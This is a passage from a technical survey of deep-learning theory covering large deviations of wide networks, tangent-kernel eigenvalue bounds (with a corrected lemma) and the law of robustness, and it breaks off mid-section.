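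They illustrate this with a million draws of a network with four hidden layers of four neurons each. The width of four matters because in a wide layer the heavy part of the tail starts so far out that a million draws would rarely reach it. The estimated tails look parallel to lines with the predicted slopes, but the authors placed those lines by hand. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) reports a similar simulation in which the tails get heavier through 100 layers.

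### How far out the heavy tail begins

Large-deviation theory makes this distance precise. A large deviation principle with speed n and rate function I means that the probability of an outcome near z falls like exp(−nI(z)) as n grows, ignoring subexponential factors. *Functional large deviations for wide deep neural networks with Gaussian initialization* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026) proves such a principle for networks with any Lipschitz activation, where the inputs are fixed and only the Gaussian weights are random. It applies to the network's output divided by √n, as a function on any closed and bounded set of inputs, when every hidden width is at least of order n.

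Vogel's *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (2024) already covered finitely many inputs. Macci and colleagues found a gap in one step of its proof and filled it with a different argument, based on convex analysis. To extend the result from finitely many inputs to a whole set, they also show that the output is very unlikely to change abruptly between nearby inputs.

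Their rate function has a recursive form. For one input, let q_k be the average squared activation at layer k. Given q_{k−1}, the neurons of layer k are independent, so Cramér's theorem for averages gives the term that an unusual q_k adds to the rate. The last layer is Gaussian given q_{L−1}, and an output of z√n adds z²/(2q_{L−1}) when its weights have variance 1/n_{L−1}. The rate function is the smallest total over all choices of q_1, …, q_{L−1}. If a layer is much wider than n, any deviation in it makes the total infinite, so only the narrowest layers contribute to a rare event.

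For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width n, He initialisation and an input of squared length d, the output has variance 2, so a Gaussian with the same variance would give the rate z²/4. At z = 1 this is 0.25, while minimising the total rate gives 0.18. Such an output is most likely to come from a hidden layer with 1.7 times its usual squared length, combined with output weights that are less extreme than a hidden layer of the usual length would require.

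With 100 neurons, z = 1 corresponds to an output of 10, about seven standard deviations from zero. The exponents imply that this output is about 900 times more likely than under the Gaussian, although its probability is still of order 10⁻⁸. With 1000 neurons, the same output is only about four times more likely than under the Gaussian.

For large z, each layer's contribution to the rate function is proportional to q_k/q_{k−1}, and the sum is smallest when all L layers contribute equally. The rate function then grows like z^(2/L), the exponent that Vladimirova et al. found. So the output has a nearly Gaussian tail until it reaches order √n, and a heavier one beyond that. Similarly, Adamczak's bound changes at √N because a deviation of that size requires the feature matrix itself to be unusually large.

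The large deviation principle gives the exact exponent but no bound at any particular width, and it doesn't cover random data. Adamczak's theorems hold for every width and sample size and for all Lipschitz functions of the features, but their constant is unspecified. A proof about a finite network therefore needs a bound like Adamczak's. For the output at fixed inputs, Macci and colleagues' rate function shows how much such a bound could still improve.

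## Using feature concentration to bound the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel

Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the network's output at x_i with respect to all the weights. The neural tangent kernel is JJᵀ, with smallest eigenvalue λ. The error Φ satisfies ‖∇Φ‖² ≥ 2λΦ, so it shrinks exponentially if λ stays above some λ_0 > 0 during training. For gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, dΦ/dt = −‖∇Φ‖² ≤ −2λ_0Φ, so Φ(t) ≤ exp(−2λ_0t)Φ(0).

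A positive λ at initialisation is enough to show that a network can fit any real labels. J then has rank N, so for any vector Y of labels there is a direction v in weight space with Jv = Y. Moving the initial weights θ to θ + εv changes the output at x_i by about εy_i. This change divided by ε is itself the output of a network with the same depth and twice as many neurons in each hidden layer. Half of these neurons use the weights θ + εv, the other half use θ, and the last layer subtracts the two outputs and divides by ε. Nguyen and colleagues prove their memorisation corollary this way. Saratchandran and colleagues leave out the subtraction, but without it the quotient diverges as ε shrinks unless the initial output is zero. The corollary shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

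The most direct way to bound λ is to compare each entry of the kernel with its infinite-width limit. Errors in the entries of an N × N matrix can produce an eigenvalue error N times as large, so the entries must be accurate to order 1/N. With the convergence rate available to Nguyen and colleagues, every layer then needs about N⁴ neurons. Their argument uses feature concentration instead and requires only one layer with about N neurons.

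### From the whole kernel to one layer

The gradient of the output with respect to W_{k+1} is the outer product of f_k(x) and a vector b_{k+1}(x), the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs of the neurons in layer k + 1. The inner product of two outer products is the product of the two inner products. Let F_k and B_k be the matrices with rows f_k(x_i) and b_k(x_i), and let ∘ denote multiplication entry by entry. Then

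JJᵀ = Σ_{k=0}^{L−1} (F_kF_kᵀ) ∘ (B_{k+1}B_{k+1}ᵀ).

By a theorem of Schur, if P and Q have no negative eigenvalues, the smallest eigenvalue of P ∘ Q is at least the smallest eigenvalue of P times the smallest diagonal entry of Q. Therefore

λ ≥ Σ_k λ_min(F_kF_kᵀ) · min_i ‖b_{k+1}(x_i)‖².

The lengths of the vectors b_{k+1}(x_i) concentrate by a layer-by-layer argument like the one for the features. For the output layer, b_L = 1. Nguyen and colleagues write 1/√N, which would weaken the bound by a factor of N, but their theorem uses the correct value.

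It is now enough to find one layer k whose conjugate kernel F_kF_kᵀ has a large smallest eigenvalue. This matrix has rank at most n_k, so the method needs n_k ≥ N.

With the earlier layers fixed, F_kF_kᵀ is a sum of n_k independent matrices s_js_jᵀ, where s_j lists the activations of neuron j on the N data points. Let ρ be the smallest eigenvalue of the mean E[s_js_jᵀ]. The matrix Chernoff inequality, a version of the Chernoff bound for sums of random matrices, shows that λ_min(F_kF_kᵀ) is at least n_kρ/4 with probability 1 − δ, provided that n_k is large compared with the ratio β_k²‖F_{k−1}‖²/ρ, up to logarithms. Here ‖F_{k−1}‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of N feature vectors, or about N·M_{k−1}. If ρ is of order β_k²M_{k−1}, the ratio is of order N and the width condition becomes

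n_k ≥ C N log N log(N/δ).

For N = 60,000, δ = 0.01 and C = 1, this is about 10 million neurons.

The matrix Chernoff inequality requires bounded matrices, so the proof discards neurons with unusually long s_j. To bound what this removes, it multiplies the probabilities of ‖s_j‖ > t and ‖s_j‖ > √q as if the two events were independent. But one event contains the other, so the probability that both occur is the smaller of the two. Since max(t², q) ≥ (t² + q)/2, the final bound still holds, with a constant worse by a factor of 2.

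### Hermite powers and Gershgorin's theorem

To bound ρ, write a_i = f_{k−1}(x_i) and let t_ij be the cosine of the angle between a_i and a_j. Expanding ReLU in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, gives the entries of E[s_js_jᵀ] as

β_k² ‖a_i‖‖a_j‖ (m_0 + m_1t_ij + m_2t_ij² + …).

The coefficients m_r are the squared Hermite coefficients of ReLU. They are positive for r = 1 and every even r, and zero for odd r ≥ 3. The values at r = 2, 4 and 8 are m_2 = 0.080, m_4 = 0.0066 and m_8 = 0.0009, and for large even r the coefficients fall like r^(−5/2).

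For each r, the matrix with entries t_ij^r has no negative eigenvalues, because it is the matrix of inner products between the r-fold tensor powers of the vectors a_i/‖a_i‖. We can therefore keep a single even power r and drop the rest. High powers are useful because they leave the diagonal entries at 1 and shrink the others.

By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies within some row's sum of absolute off-diagonal entries of that row's diagonal entry. So

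ρ ≥ β_k² m_r · min_i ‖a_i‖² · (1 − (N − 1) max_{i≠j} |t_ij|^r).

When k = 1, the vectors a_i are the inputs. Suppose these are N = 60,000 standard Gaussian vectors with d = 1000. The largest |t_ij| among the 1.8 billion pairs is about 0.2. The subtracted term is then 3.8 for r = 6, which makes the bound vacuous, and 0.15 for r = 8, which gives ρ ≥ 0.00075 β_1² min_i‖x_i‖². Using the actual row sums instead of N times the largest entry raises the bound about sevenfold, since for r = 4 the row sums are about 3N/d² = 0.18.

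For k ≥ 2 the vectors a_i are ReLU features, and the cosines between them do not go to zero as the width grows. After one layer, the features of two independent Gaussian inputs have a cosine of about 0.32, so N·t^r tends to infinity with N for any fixed r. Nguyen and colleagues therefore centre the features before applying Gershgorin's theorem, but the published proof has an error at this step.

### The error in Lemma 5.4

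From here on, drop the layer index. F has rows f(x_i), F̃ has rows f̃(x_i), μ is the data mean, and v is the vector with entries v_i = μ·f̃(x_i). If **1** is the vector of N ones, multiplying out gives

FFᵀ = F̃F̃ᵀ + D, where D = ‖μ‖²**11**ᵀ + v**1**ᵀ + **1**vᵀ.

A ⪰ B means that A − B has no negative eigenvalues, and A^∘r is the matrix whose entries are the r-th powers of the entries of A. According to Lemma 5.4, as published at ICML 2021, (FFᵀ)^∘r ⪰ (F̃F̃ᵀ)^∘r with high probability for every integer r > 0. Centring would then not raise the smallest eigenvalue, so a lower bound for the centred features would also hold for the original ones.

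For r = 1, the claim is that D has no negative eigenvalues. With two data points, the determinant of D is

(‖μ‖² + 2v_1)(‖μ‖² + 2v_2) − (‖μ‖² + v_1 + v_2)² = −(v_1 − v_2)².

This determinant is negative whenever v_1 ≠ v_2, so D has a negative eigenvalue. With more data points, each pair gives a determinant of the same form, so the claim fails unless all the v_i are equal.

Feature concentration makes each v_i much smaller than ‖μ‖², but it doesn't make the negative eigenvalue small. That eigenvalue is about −N·Var(v_i)/‖μ‖², and v_i/‖μ‖ is the component of the centred features along a fixed direction. When the Lipschitz constant is of order 1, the variance of this component is also of order 1, so the eigenvalue is of order −N. In the earlier example of one layer with 1000 inputs and 1000 neurons, it is about −0.84N, or −84 for 100 data points.

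The failure at r = 1 does not refute the claim for larger r, but it rules out the natural proof. That proof uses Schur's product theorem, which gives A^∘r ⪰ B^∘r if A ⪰ B and B is positive semidefinite, so it needs the inequality to hold at r = 1.

In the August 2022 version, Nguyen and colleagues complete the square:

D = aaᵀ − vvᵀ/‖μ‖², where a = ‖μ‖**1** + v/‖μ‖.

Dropping aaᵀ leaves FFᵀ ⪰ R, with R = F̃F̃ᵀ − vvᵀ/‖μ‖². R is also positive semidefinite, so (FFᵀ)^∘r ⪰ R^∘r for every r. These inequalities hold for every data set and every draw of the weights with μ ≠ 0, and they don't require concentration.

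Lemma 5.5 now has to bound the smallest eigenvalue of R^∘r instead of (F̃F̃ᵀ)^∘r. The new proof expands R^∘r with the binomial theorem, applies Gershgorin's theorem to the first term, (F̃F̃ᵀ)^∘r, and shows that the other terms have smaller operator norms. These other terms contain powers of v_i/‖μ‖, so the proof needs the lower bound on ‖μ‖ from Lemma C.2. They also contain lower powers of F̃F̃ᵀ, for which Gershgorin's theorem is less effective. As a result, N^(2/(r−0.1)) becomes N^(2/(r/2−0.1)) in part of the failure probability, and r must be twice as large to compensate.

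There is a shorter proof. R is the matrix of inner products between the features after projecting out the direction of μ. Let Π be this projection. Since Πμ = 0, we have Πf(x_i) = Πf̃(x_i), so FFᵀ ⪰ FΠFᵀ = R. We can then apply Gershgorin's theorem directly to R^∘r:

- The diagonal entry R_ii is Z(x_i)² minus the square of the component of f̃(x_i) along μ. By Lemma C.3 the first term is of order M for all data points, where M is the expected squared feature length. The component along μ is a Lipschitz function of x_i with mean zero, so its square is much smaller than M with high probability.
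- For the off-diagonal entry R_ij, fix x_j. Then R_ij is a function of x_i with mean zero and Lipschitz constant at most K·Z(x_j), where K is the Lipschitz constant of f. Lipschitz concentration gives P(|R_ij| > t) ≤ 2exp(−ct²/(K²Z(x_j)²)) over x_i.

This avoids both the binomial expansion and the lower bound on ‖μ‖, and r does not have to double.

It remains to choose t. Nguyen and colleagues take t = M·N^(−1/(r−0.1)), which makes N·t^r smaller than M^r by a factor of N^(−0.1/(r−0.1)). This factor tends to zero very slowly; for r = 8, it falls below 1/2 only when N exceeds 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³. Taking t to be a small constant times M·N^(−1/r) instead makes N·t^r a small constant fraction of M^r for every N. A union bound over pairs then gives a failure probability of order N² exp(−cM/(K²N^(2/r))).

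Simulating λ could not have revealed the error, because the final theorem is true despite it. A one-line check of the lemma's simplest case, with r = 1 and two data points, does reveal it. Inequalities of the form A ⪰ B are worth checking this way whenever a proof justifies them by calling a term "small". Here the entries of v**1**ᵀ + **1**vᵀ are small compared with those of ‖μ‖²**11**ᵀ, but ‖μ‖²**11**ᵀ is zero on every vector whose entries sum to zero, so adding even a tiny perturbation can make it indefinite.

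### What one wide layer gives

Theorem 4.1 of Nguyen and colleagues is simplest under He initialisation. If layer k satisfies the width condition above, λ is at least of order n_k. It is at most of order d + n_1 + … + n_{L−1}, because the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed any diagonal entry of the kernel. The two bounds match up to constants, which may depend on the depth, if layer k is also the widest layer. Layer k can be anywhere between the input and output.

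The probability, jointly over the weights and the data, is at least

1 − δ − N² exp(−Ω(min_{l<k} n_l / (N^(2/(r−0.1)) log n_1 ⋯ log n_{k−2}))) − N Σ_l exp(−Ω(n_l)) − N exp(−Ω(d)),

where the minimum includes n_0 = d. Layers after the wide one appear only in the terms N exp(−Ω(n_l)), so a width of a large constant times log N is enough for them. The input and the layers before the wide one need more. According to the paper, all the other layers can have polylogarithmic widths, but for fixed r the factor N^(2/(r−0.1)) is a power of N, and every earlier width must exceed it. With r = 8 and N = 60,000 the factor is only 16, so a few hundred neurons could be enough if the hidden constants are close to 1. Truly polylogarithmic widths would require r to grow with log N. The lower bound on λ would then lose a power of log N, and the proof would have to track how its constants depend on r.

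Nguyen and colleagues tested the scaling on networks with L = 3, averaging over 50 trials. In the first experiment, they used standard Gaussian weights, divided the kernel by n_1n_2/4, and varied d with N and the widths fixed. The smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with d. In the second, they used He initialisation, set n_1 = 8N, and varied N with d and n_2 fixed. The smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with N, as the theorem predicts for a wide layer of 8N neurons. Both experiments support the predicted orders of magnitude, but they don't test whether N neurons are necessary.

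Saratchandran and colleagues extend the argument to cosine activations and report a faster rate, with λ of order n_k^(3/2). Their proof does not establish this rate because it relies on an incorrect formula for the squared feature length. For weights of variance 1/n_{l−1}, the formula gives order d^(1/4)n_2 at the second layer, but a cosine is at most 1 in absolute value, so the squared length of n_2 activations is at most n_2.

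### From N neurons to √N

A network with two consecutive layers of √N neurons already has N weights between them, and in principle N weights can be enough to fit N labels. The argument above can't reach this regime, because it uses Schur's theorem to separate the features from the vectors b_{k+1}, and the feature matrix alone has rank at most √N. Bombari and colleagues keep the two together. They use only the gradient with respect to the weights between the last two hidden layers. For input x_i, this gradient is the tensor product

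f_{L−2}(x_i) ⊗ b_{L−1}(x_i),

which has n_{L−2}n_{L−1} coordinates. With the weights fixed, the N gradients are independent because the data points are. If they were also centred, long and nearly perpendicular, their matrix of inner products would have a smallest eigenvalue of order n_{L−2}n_{L−1}.

The proof centres the features first, then the vectors b_{L−1}, then the whole product. It handles the first two steps together because each alone produces a large negative eigenvalue, like the one in Lemma 5.4, and the largest such terms cancel. The third step uses the same algebra as the repaired lemma, with the gradients in place of the features. The difference between the two kernels is a positive semidefinite matrix minus vvᵀ/‖m‖², where m is the mean gradient. Subtracting vvᵀ/‖m‖² directly is good enough here because its operator norm is of order N, up to logarithms, while the eigenvalue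 to be preserved is of order n_{L−2}n_{L−1}, which is larger by assumption. In the setting of Nguyen and colleagues, the layer below the wide one can have far fewer than N neurons, so subtracting a term of order N would make the bound useless.

Bounding v, and later the centred gradients themselves, takes a different concentration inequality. The component of u ⊗ w along a fixed matrix A is uᵀAw, which is quadratic in the features and so is not a Lipschitz function of the input. The Hanson–Wright inequality covers this case. In Adamczak's version, if y has mean zero and Lipschitz concentration, then

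P(|yᵀAy − E yᵀAy| > t) ≤ 2exp(−c min(t²/‖A‖_F², t/‖A‖)),

where ‖A‖ is the operator norm of A and ‖A‖_F is its length as one long vector. The proof applies this to the vector y that joins the centred features and the centred b_{L−1}, with the weights fixed. For y to have Lipschitz concentration, b_{L−1} must be a Lipschitz function of the input. It contains the derivative of the activation function, so the derivative must be Lipschitz. This is why the theorem requires smooth activations. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and Lipschitz concentration says nothing about discontinuous functions.

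The last ingredient is a bound on the smallest eigenvalue for independent rows with exponential tails. Let P = n_{L−2}n_{L−1} and suppose each row has squared length of order P. The smallest eigenvalue is then at least of order P minus an error of

Cξ²P(N/P)^(1/4),

where ξ measures the scale of the tails. If ξ is of order log N, the error is negligible when P is much larger than N log⁸N, which is exactly the condition in the theorem. The conclusion is that λ is at least of order n_{L−2}n_{L−1}, for last-layer weights with variance of order 1.

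The bound holds with probability at least 1 − CN exp(−c log² n_{L−1}) − C exp(−c log² N). These failure terms are not exponentially small in the width, and the first is small only if exp(−c log² n_{L−1}) is much smaller than 1/N. The paper therefore assumes that n_{L−1} is at least N^γ for some γ > 0.

Bombari and colleagues point out that, if logarithms are ignored, equal widths require N to be much smaller than d², and that standard data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 meet this condition. None of their examples meet it when the logarithms are included. For N = 60,000, log⁸N is about 200 million, and two equal layers would need about 3.6 million neurons each, compared with 245 without the logarithms. Going from N to √N improves the growth rate, but at this size the formal requirement is only about three times smaller than the 10 million neurons in the earlier calculation.

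The result also requires each layer to be at most a constant factor wider than the previous one. The product n_{L−2}n_{L−1} is then at most of order d², so d must be larger than √N, whereas Nguyen and colleagues only need d to be larger than a small power of N.

Smoothness also allows Bombari and colleagues to follow the kernel during training. They duplicate each neuron of the last hidden layer with the opposite output weight, so the network starts with output zero, and they multiply the variance of the output weights by γ = d³N². Large output weights make the output very sensitive to the earlier weights, so the earlier weights need to move only a short distance to fit the labels, and the kernel hardly changes. Gradient descent then reduces the error to zero at an exponential rate. With the largest learning rate the theorem allows and n_{L−2} of order d, each step is guaranteed to reduce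 the error by a factor of about 1 − c/N, so on the order of N steps are enough to reduce it by a factor of e. Nguyen and colleagues prove no such result for ReLU, because the gradient of a ReLU network is not a Lipschitz function of the weights.

In an experiment with four-layer ReLU networks trained using Adam on random Gaussian inputs and labels, the final loss dropped from 1 to 0 once the widths reached order √N. This suggests that the smoothness assumption comes from the method of proof.

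### Data with no distribution at all

Both theorems assume Lipschitz concentration, but Gershgorin's theorem can be applied without it, because a high enough power r makes any cosine with absolute value below 1 small. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and are δ-separated, meaning that x_i is at distance at least δ from both x_j and −x_j for all i ≠ j. Then |t_ij| ≤ 1 − δ²/2, and a power r of about 2log(2N)/δ² brings the sum of the off-diagonal entries in each row below 1/2. For the infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, the power-series coefficients of the first-layer part of the tangent kernel decrease like r^(−3/2). So λ is at least of order δ³/(log N)^(3/2) for any such data set, in any dimension.

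Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK …*, improve the power of δ and also treat finite widths. They take K to be the infinite-width kernel and, for a unit vector z, write zᵀKz as the average of (Σ_i z_iψ(u·x_i))² over directions u on the sphere, where ψ is ReLU or its derivative. They bound this average from below by expanding the sum in spherical harmonics, which take the place of the Hermite polynomials. For one hidden layer, d ≥ 3 and an output divided by √n_1, they show that λ is at least of order d^(−3)δ², up to logarithmic factors.

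They also prove an upper bound of order δ′ on the smallest eigenvalue, where δ′ is the distance between the two closest points. When two inputs are separated by a small angle δ′, only a fraction δ′/π of the neurons are active for one input but not the other, so the two gradients are nearly the same and the kernel is nearly singular. The true exponent of δ′ is therefore between 1 and 2.

For points drawn uniformly from the sphere, these bounds become N^(−4/(d−1)) and N^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, N = 60,000 gives a range of 0.64 to 0.80 for d = 100, but 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for d = 3. For uniform data, λ stays of order 1, up to logarithms, exactly when d is at least of order log N. Lipschitz concentration with a useful exponent doesn't cover the low-dimensional case, because 60,000 points in three dimensions can't all be nearly perpendicular to one another.

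The table sets out the assumptions, ignoring logarithms except where they decide the condition.

| Result | Activation | Widths | Data | Smallest eigenvalue λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | ReLU | One layer of N log²N; earlier layers above a small power of N; later layers above log N | Lipschitz concentration; d above a small power of N | At least of order n_k for the wide layer k (He initialisation) |
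| Bombari and colleagues | Lipschitz with Lipschitz derivative, not linear | n_{L−2}n_{L−1} above N log⁸N; each layer at most a constant factor wider than the last | Lipschitz concentration; d above √N | At least of order n_{L−2}n_{L−1} (output weights of variance 1) |
| Karhadkar and colleagues, one hidden layer | ReLU | n_1 above ‖X‖²d³/δ² | Any δ-separated points on the unit sphere | Between d^(−3)δ² and δ′ (output divided by √n_1) |
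| Karhadkar and colleagues, deep | ReLU | n_1 above Nd³/δ⁴; widths never increase after the first layer; last hidden layer above 2^L log N | Any δ-separated points on the unit sphere | Between d^(−3)δ⁴ and L (normalised output) |

Concentration still lowers the width requirement. The condition of Karhadkar and colleagues for one hidden layer contains ‖X‖², the squared operator norm of the data matrix. For arbitrary unit vectors this can be as large as N, for example when the points cluster around one direction. If the data concentrate around a mean of zero, no direction has much more than the average variance, and ‖X‖² is of order 1 + N/d. For 60,000 uniform points with d = 1000, it is about 76. So for uniform data with d at least of order log N, a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only about N weights in total, up to logarithmic factors, instead of N neurons.

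Assuming concentration makes a larger difference in deep networks. Without a distributional assumption, the wide layer must be the first one, and the bound on λ gets worse as the data points get closer together. With concentration, the wide layer can be anywhere, and λ remains on the order of that layer's width. No theorem in the table covers deep ReLU networks with about √N neurons per layer, even for Gaussian data.

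## Extending the bound to weights fitted to the data

Every bound so far assumes that the weights are fixed before the inputs are drawn. Trained weights depend on the training data, so the bounds do not apply at the training points. The weights are still independent of a fresh input, so a bound on the trained network's Lipschitz constant gives concentration for that input.

### One neuron chosen after the data

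Take N = 1000 standard Gaussian inputs with d = 1000, and give each a label y_i = ±1 by a fair coin flip. For a unit vector w, let

A(w) = (1/N) Σ_i y_i (w·x_i)

measure how well the linear neuron w·x agrees with the labels. If we fix w before drawing the data, A(w) is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√N, or about 0.03. It reaches 1 with probability at most exp(−500).

If we draw the data first and then point w along Σ_i y_i x_i, which has length about √(Nd), A(w) is about √(d/N) = 1. The neuron still has Lipschitz constant 1, but the event that previously had probability exp(−500) now happens nearly every time. On fresh inputs with fresh labels, its agreement drops back to about zero.

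### Paying for the choice with a net

The usual way to extend the bound to fitted weights is to prove it for all possible weights at once. There are infinitely many, so we first replace them with a finite list, called a net. A net of resolution r for a set is a finite list of its points such that every point of the set lies within r of a listed point. The set's covering number at resolution r is the size of its smallest such net.

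The unit ball in p dimensions has an r-net of at most (1 + 2/r)^p points. We can build one by adding points of the ball that are more than r away from all earlier ones until no more fit. The balls of radius r/2 around these points don't overlap, and they all lie in a ball of radius 1 + r/2, so comparing volumes gives the bound.

For the neuron, r = 1/2 is enough. A(w) is linear in w, so if its maximum over unit vectors is t, some point of the net has A(w) ≥ t/2. For a single w this has probability at most exp(−Nt²/8), and the net has at most 5^d points, so

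P(A(w) ≥ t for some unit w) ≤ exp(d log 5 − Nt²/8).

This is small once t is somewhat above 3.6√(d/N). The true maximum is about √(d/N), so the net argument gives the right order, to within a constant factor.

In general, the exponent in the bound for one function has to exceed the logarithm of the net's size, which is roughly the number of parameters p times a logarithmic factor. This requirement rules out a uniform version of Lemma C.3, which controls the distance to the data mean at each data point. For Gaussian inputs, the lemma's exponent is at most d/8, while the first layer alone has d·n_1 weights. An average over N independent data points has an exponent about N times larger, so uniform bounds over network classes usually concern averages such as the training error.

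### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, used this argument to show that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting them at all. They scale the inputs to length about 1, so every Lipschitz constant is √d times larger than in the earlier sections, and the Gaussian inequality for a K-Lipschitz function becomes

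P(|f(x) − Ef(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−dt²/(2K²)).

In the simplest case, the labels are ±1 coin flips and f must match them exactly. The mean of f is at distance at least 1 from one of the two labels, say +1. Then f(x) = 1 has probability at most 2exp(−d/(2K²)). About N/2 points have that label, so a fixed f matches all of them with probability of order exp(−Nd/(4K²)), as long as d is much larger than K². If the net has size exp(p), up to logarithms in the exponent, some function in it can match all the labels only if K² is at least of order Nd/p.

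The full proof allows an approximate fit. Let the labels lie in [−1, 1], write g(x) = E[y|x] for the part that x predicts, and let z_i = y_i − g(x_i) be the noise, with variance σ². Suppose f has mean squared error at most σ² − ε on the data, which is what "below the noise level" means. Clipping f to [−1, 1] makes neither the fit nor the Lipschitz constant worse, so we can assume |f| ≤ 1. Expanding the square and dropping the term (g − f)² gives

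σ² − ε ≥ (1/N) Σ z_i² + (2/N) Σ z_i g(x_i) − (2/N) Σ z_i f(x_i).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the first average is at least σ² − ε/6 and the average of z_i g(x_i) is at least −ε/6, except with probability 2exp(−Nε²/512). Neither average depends on f, so the union bound doesn't increase this probability. It follows that any f that fits below the noise level satisfies (1/N) Σ z_i f(x_i) ≥ ε/4, which means it must correlate with the noise.

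Next, we split f(x_i) into its mean and its deviation from the mean. The mean contributes at most |(1/N) Σ z_i|, which is again small for all f at once. For a fixed f, the products z_i(f(x_i) − Ef) are independent, have mean zero because E[z_i|x_i] = 0, and have sub-Gaussian tails on the scale K/√d. Their average therefore reaches ε/8 with probability at most 2exp(−ε²Nd/(10⁴K²)).

The last step is the net. Suppose the p weights lie in a set of diameter B, and that changing them by a distance s changes the output by at most S·s at every input. Bubeck and Sellke take a net of resolution ε/(8S) for those weights whose functions are K-Lipschitz. Replacing a network by the nearest member of the net changes the mean squared error by at most ε/2, and the net has at most (1 + 60BS/ε)^p members. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every network in the class that fits below the noise level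 therefore has

K ≥ cε √(Nd / (p log(1 + 60BS/ε) + log(4/δ))),

where c is an absolute constant. Up to logarithms, this is the law K ≥ √(Nd/p). If at most s weights are nonzero, s replaces p up to a logarithm, even if training decides which ones to keep. Pruning a large network doesn't get around the law.

The law is informative only for p between about N and Nd. As *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out, concentration improves on Hoeffding's inequality only while K is below √d. K reaches √d when p is about N, and with far fewer parameters nothing in the class can fit the noise. When p = Nd, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 becomes possible. Bubeck and Sellke give a matching construction, which puts a smooth bump of height y_i around each x_i. It uses N(d + 1) parameters, and its bumps don't overlap much because random points on the sphere are far apart. Projecting the inputs to p/N dimensions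 first gives matching constructions for smaller p.

The same net also bounds overfitting. For any bounded 1-Lipschitz loss, the training and test losses of every K-Lipschitz network in the class differ by at most order 1/√N + K√(p/(Nd)), up to logarithmic factors.

### What the law assumes

The law needs noise in the labels. Without it, the class might contain a smooth function that predicts every label perfectly, and no lower bound on K could hold.

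The data must be independent draws from either a distribution with Lipschitz concentration or a mixture of k such distributions. Allowing mixtures matters because data with well-separated classes does not concentrate as a whole. The proof conditions on the component of each point and centres f at that component's mean. This introduces k unknown means instead of one, which is harmless if Nε² is at least 10⁴k log(8k/δ).

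Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, replaces the sub-Gaussian tail with an exponential one, which covers suitably scaled log-concave data. Let Q be p log(48BS/ε) + log(16/δ), essentially the logarithm of the net's size. The law keeps its rate and constant as long as Q ≤ 61N. This excludes the most interesting case, a network with Nd parameters, where Q is well above 61N for any sizeable d. For larger Q, the bound drops to order N√d/Q, so a Lipschitz constant of order 1 is only known to require about N√d parameters instead of Nd. Peter shows that this weakening does occur for some log-concave distributions, but the construction needs Q above 2²⁸N.

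For bounded inputs, without assuming concentration, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order ε√(N/p), without the factor d. This bound constrains smoothness very little, because fitting below the noise level already requires p to be at least of order Nε², up to logarithmic factors, and the bound is then never much above 1.

The size of the weights matters only through log(BS), so any polynomial bound on the weights is enough. In a network of depth L, S can grow like the L-th power of the other quantities, which weakens the law to √(Nd/(Lp)). If the product of the operator norms is at most polynomial, the factor L disappears.

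Some bound on the weights is still necessary, because a single real number of unlimited size can encode any finite amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke build a three-layer network with one adjustable weight, which can be as large as 2^(2^d). For any N up to 2^d/100, this network can match at least three quarters of N random labels. Its Lipschitz constant is of order d^(3/2), which is far below √(Nd) when N is much larger than d².

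### Numbers for MNIST

MNIST has N = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels, so Nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28 to fit noise in the labels. This lower bound falls to about 4 with 3 million parameters and reaches 1 only with 47 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to resist small changes to the pixels. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Since MNIST images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and so estimate the law's threshold at between about 1 and 10 million parameters. They call the comparison "highly speculative". The experiments measured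 test accuracy under a limit on the change to each pixel, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance. The prediction is also hard to refute because the effective dimension can vary by a factor of ten.

The dimension d enters the law only through the product cd, where c is the concentration constant of the data scaled to length √d. For photographs, differences in overall brightness make c fall like 1/d, so cd stays bounded and the factor d disappears from the law unless something removes this variation.

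The proved constants are also much too weak to give a useful bound for MNIST. Peter's version for sub-Gaussian data with the concentration of a standard Gaussian gives K ≥ (ε/512)√(Nd/Q), provided Nε² ≥ 4096 log(16/δ). With δ = 0.01, this requires ε ≥ 0.71, so the labels must be mostly noise. Even with ε = 1 and the smallest logarithm the theorem allows, the bound for 60,000 parameters is 0.03. It exceeds 1 only for models with at most 44 parameters, which could not fit the labels. The theorem therefore supports the law as a scaling rule, and the figures of 28 and 47 million are extrapolations from that rule.

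### Two layers with weights of any size

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj originally conjectured the law for two-layer networks without limits on the weights. For these networks p is about d·n_1, so the conjectured bound is √(N/n_1), and a smooth fit would need about one neuron per data point. In July 2026, Yitzchak Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* proved the conjecture up to one logarithm for all continuous piecewise-linear activations, including ReLU.

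No finite net covers an unbounded set of weights, so the proof covers the functions instead. Every two-layer ReLU network can be rewritten on the relevant domain as

f(x) = v·x + b + Σ_j α_j max(0, u_j·x − t_j),

where the u_j are unit vectors and no two neurons switch on along the same hyperplane. Two neurons with coefficients 10⁶ and −10⁶ on the same hyperplane simply cancel in this form.

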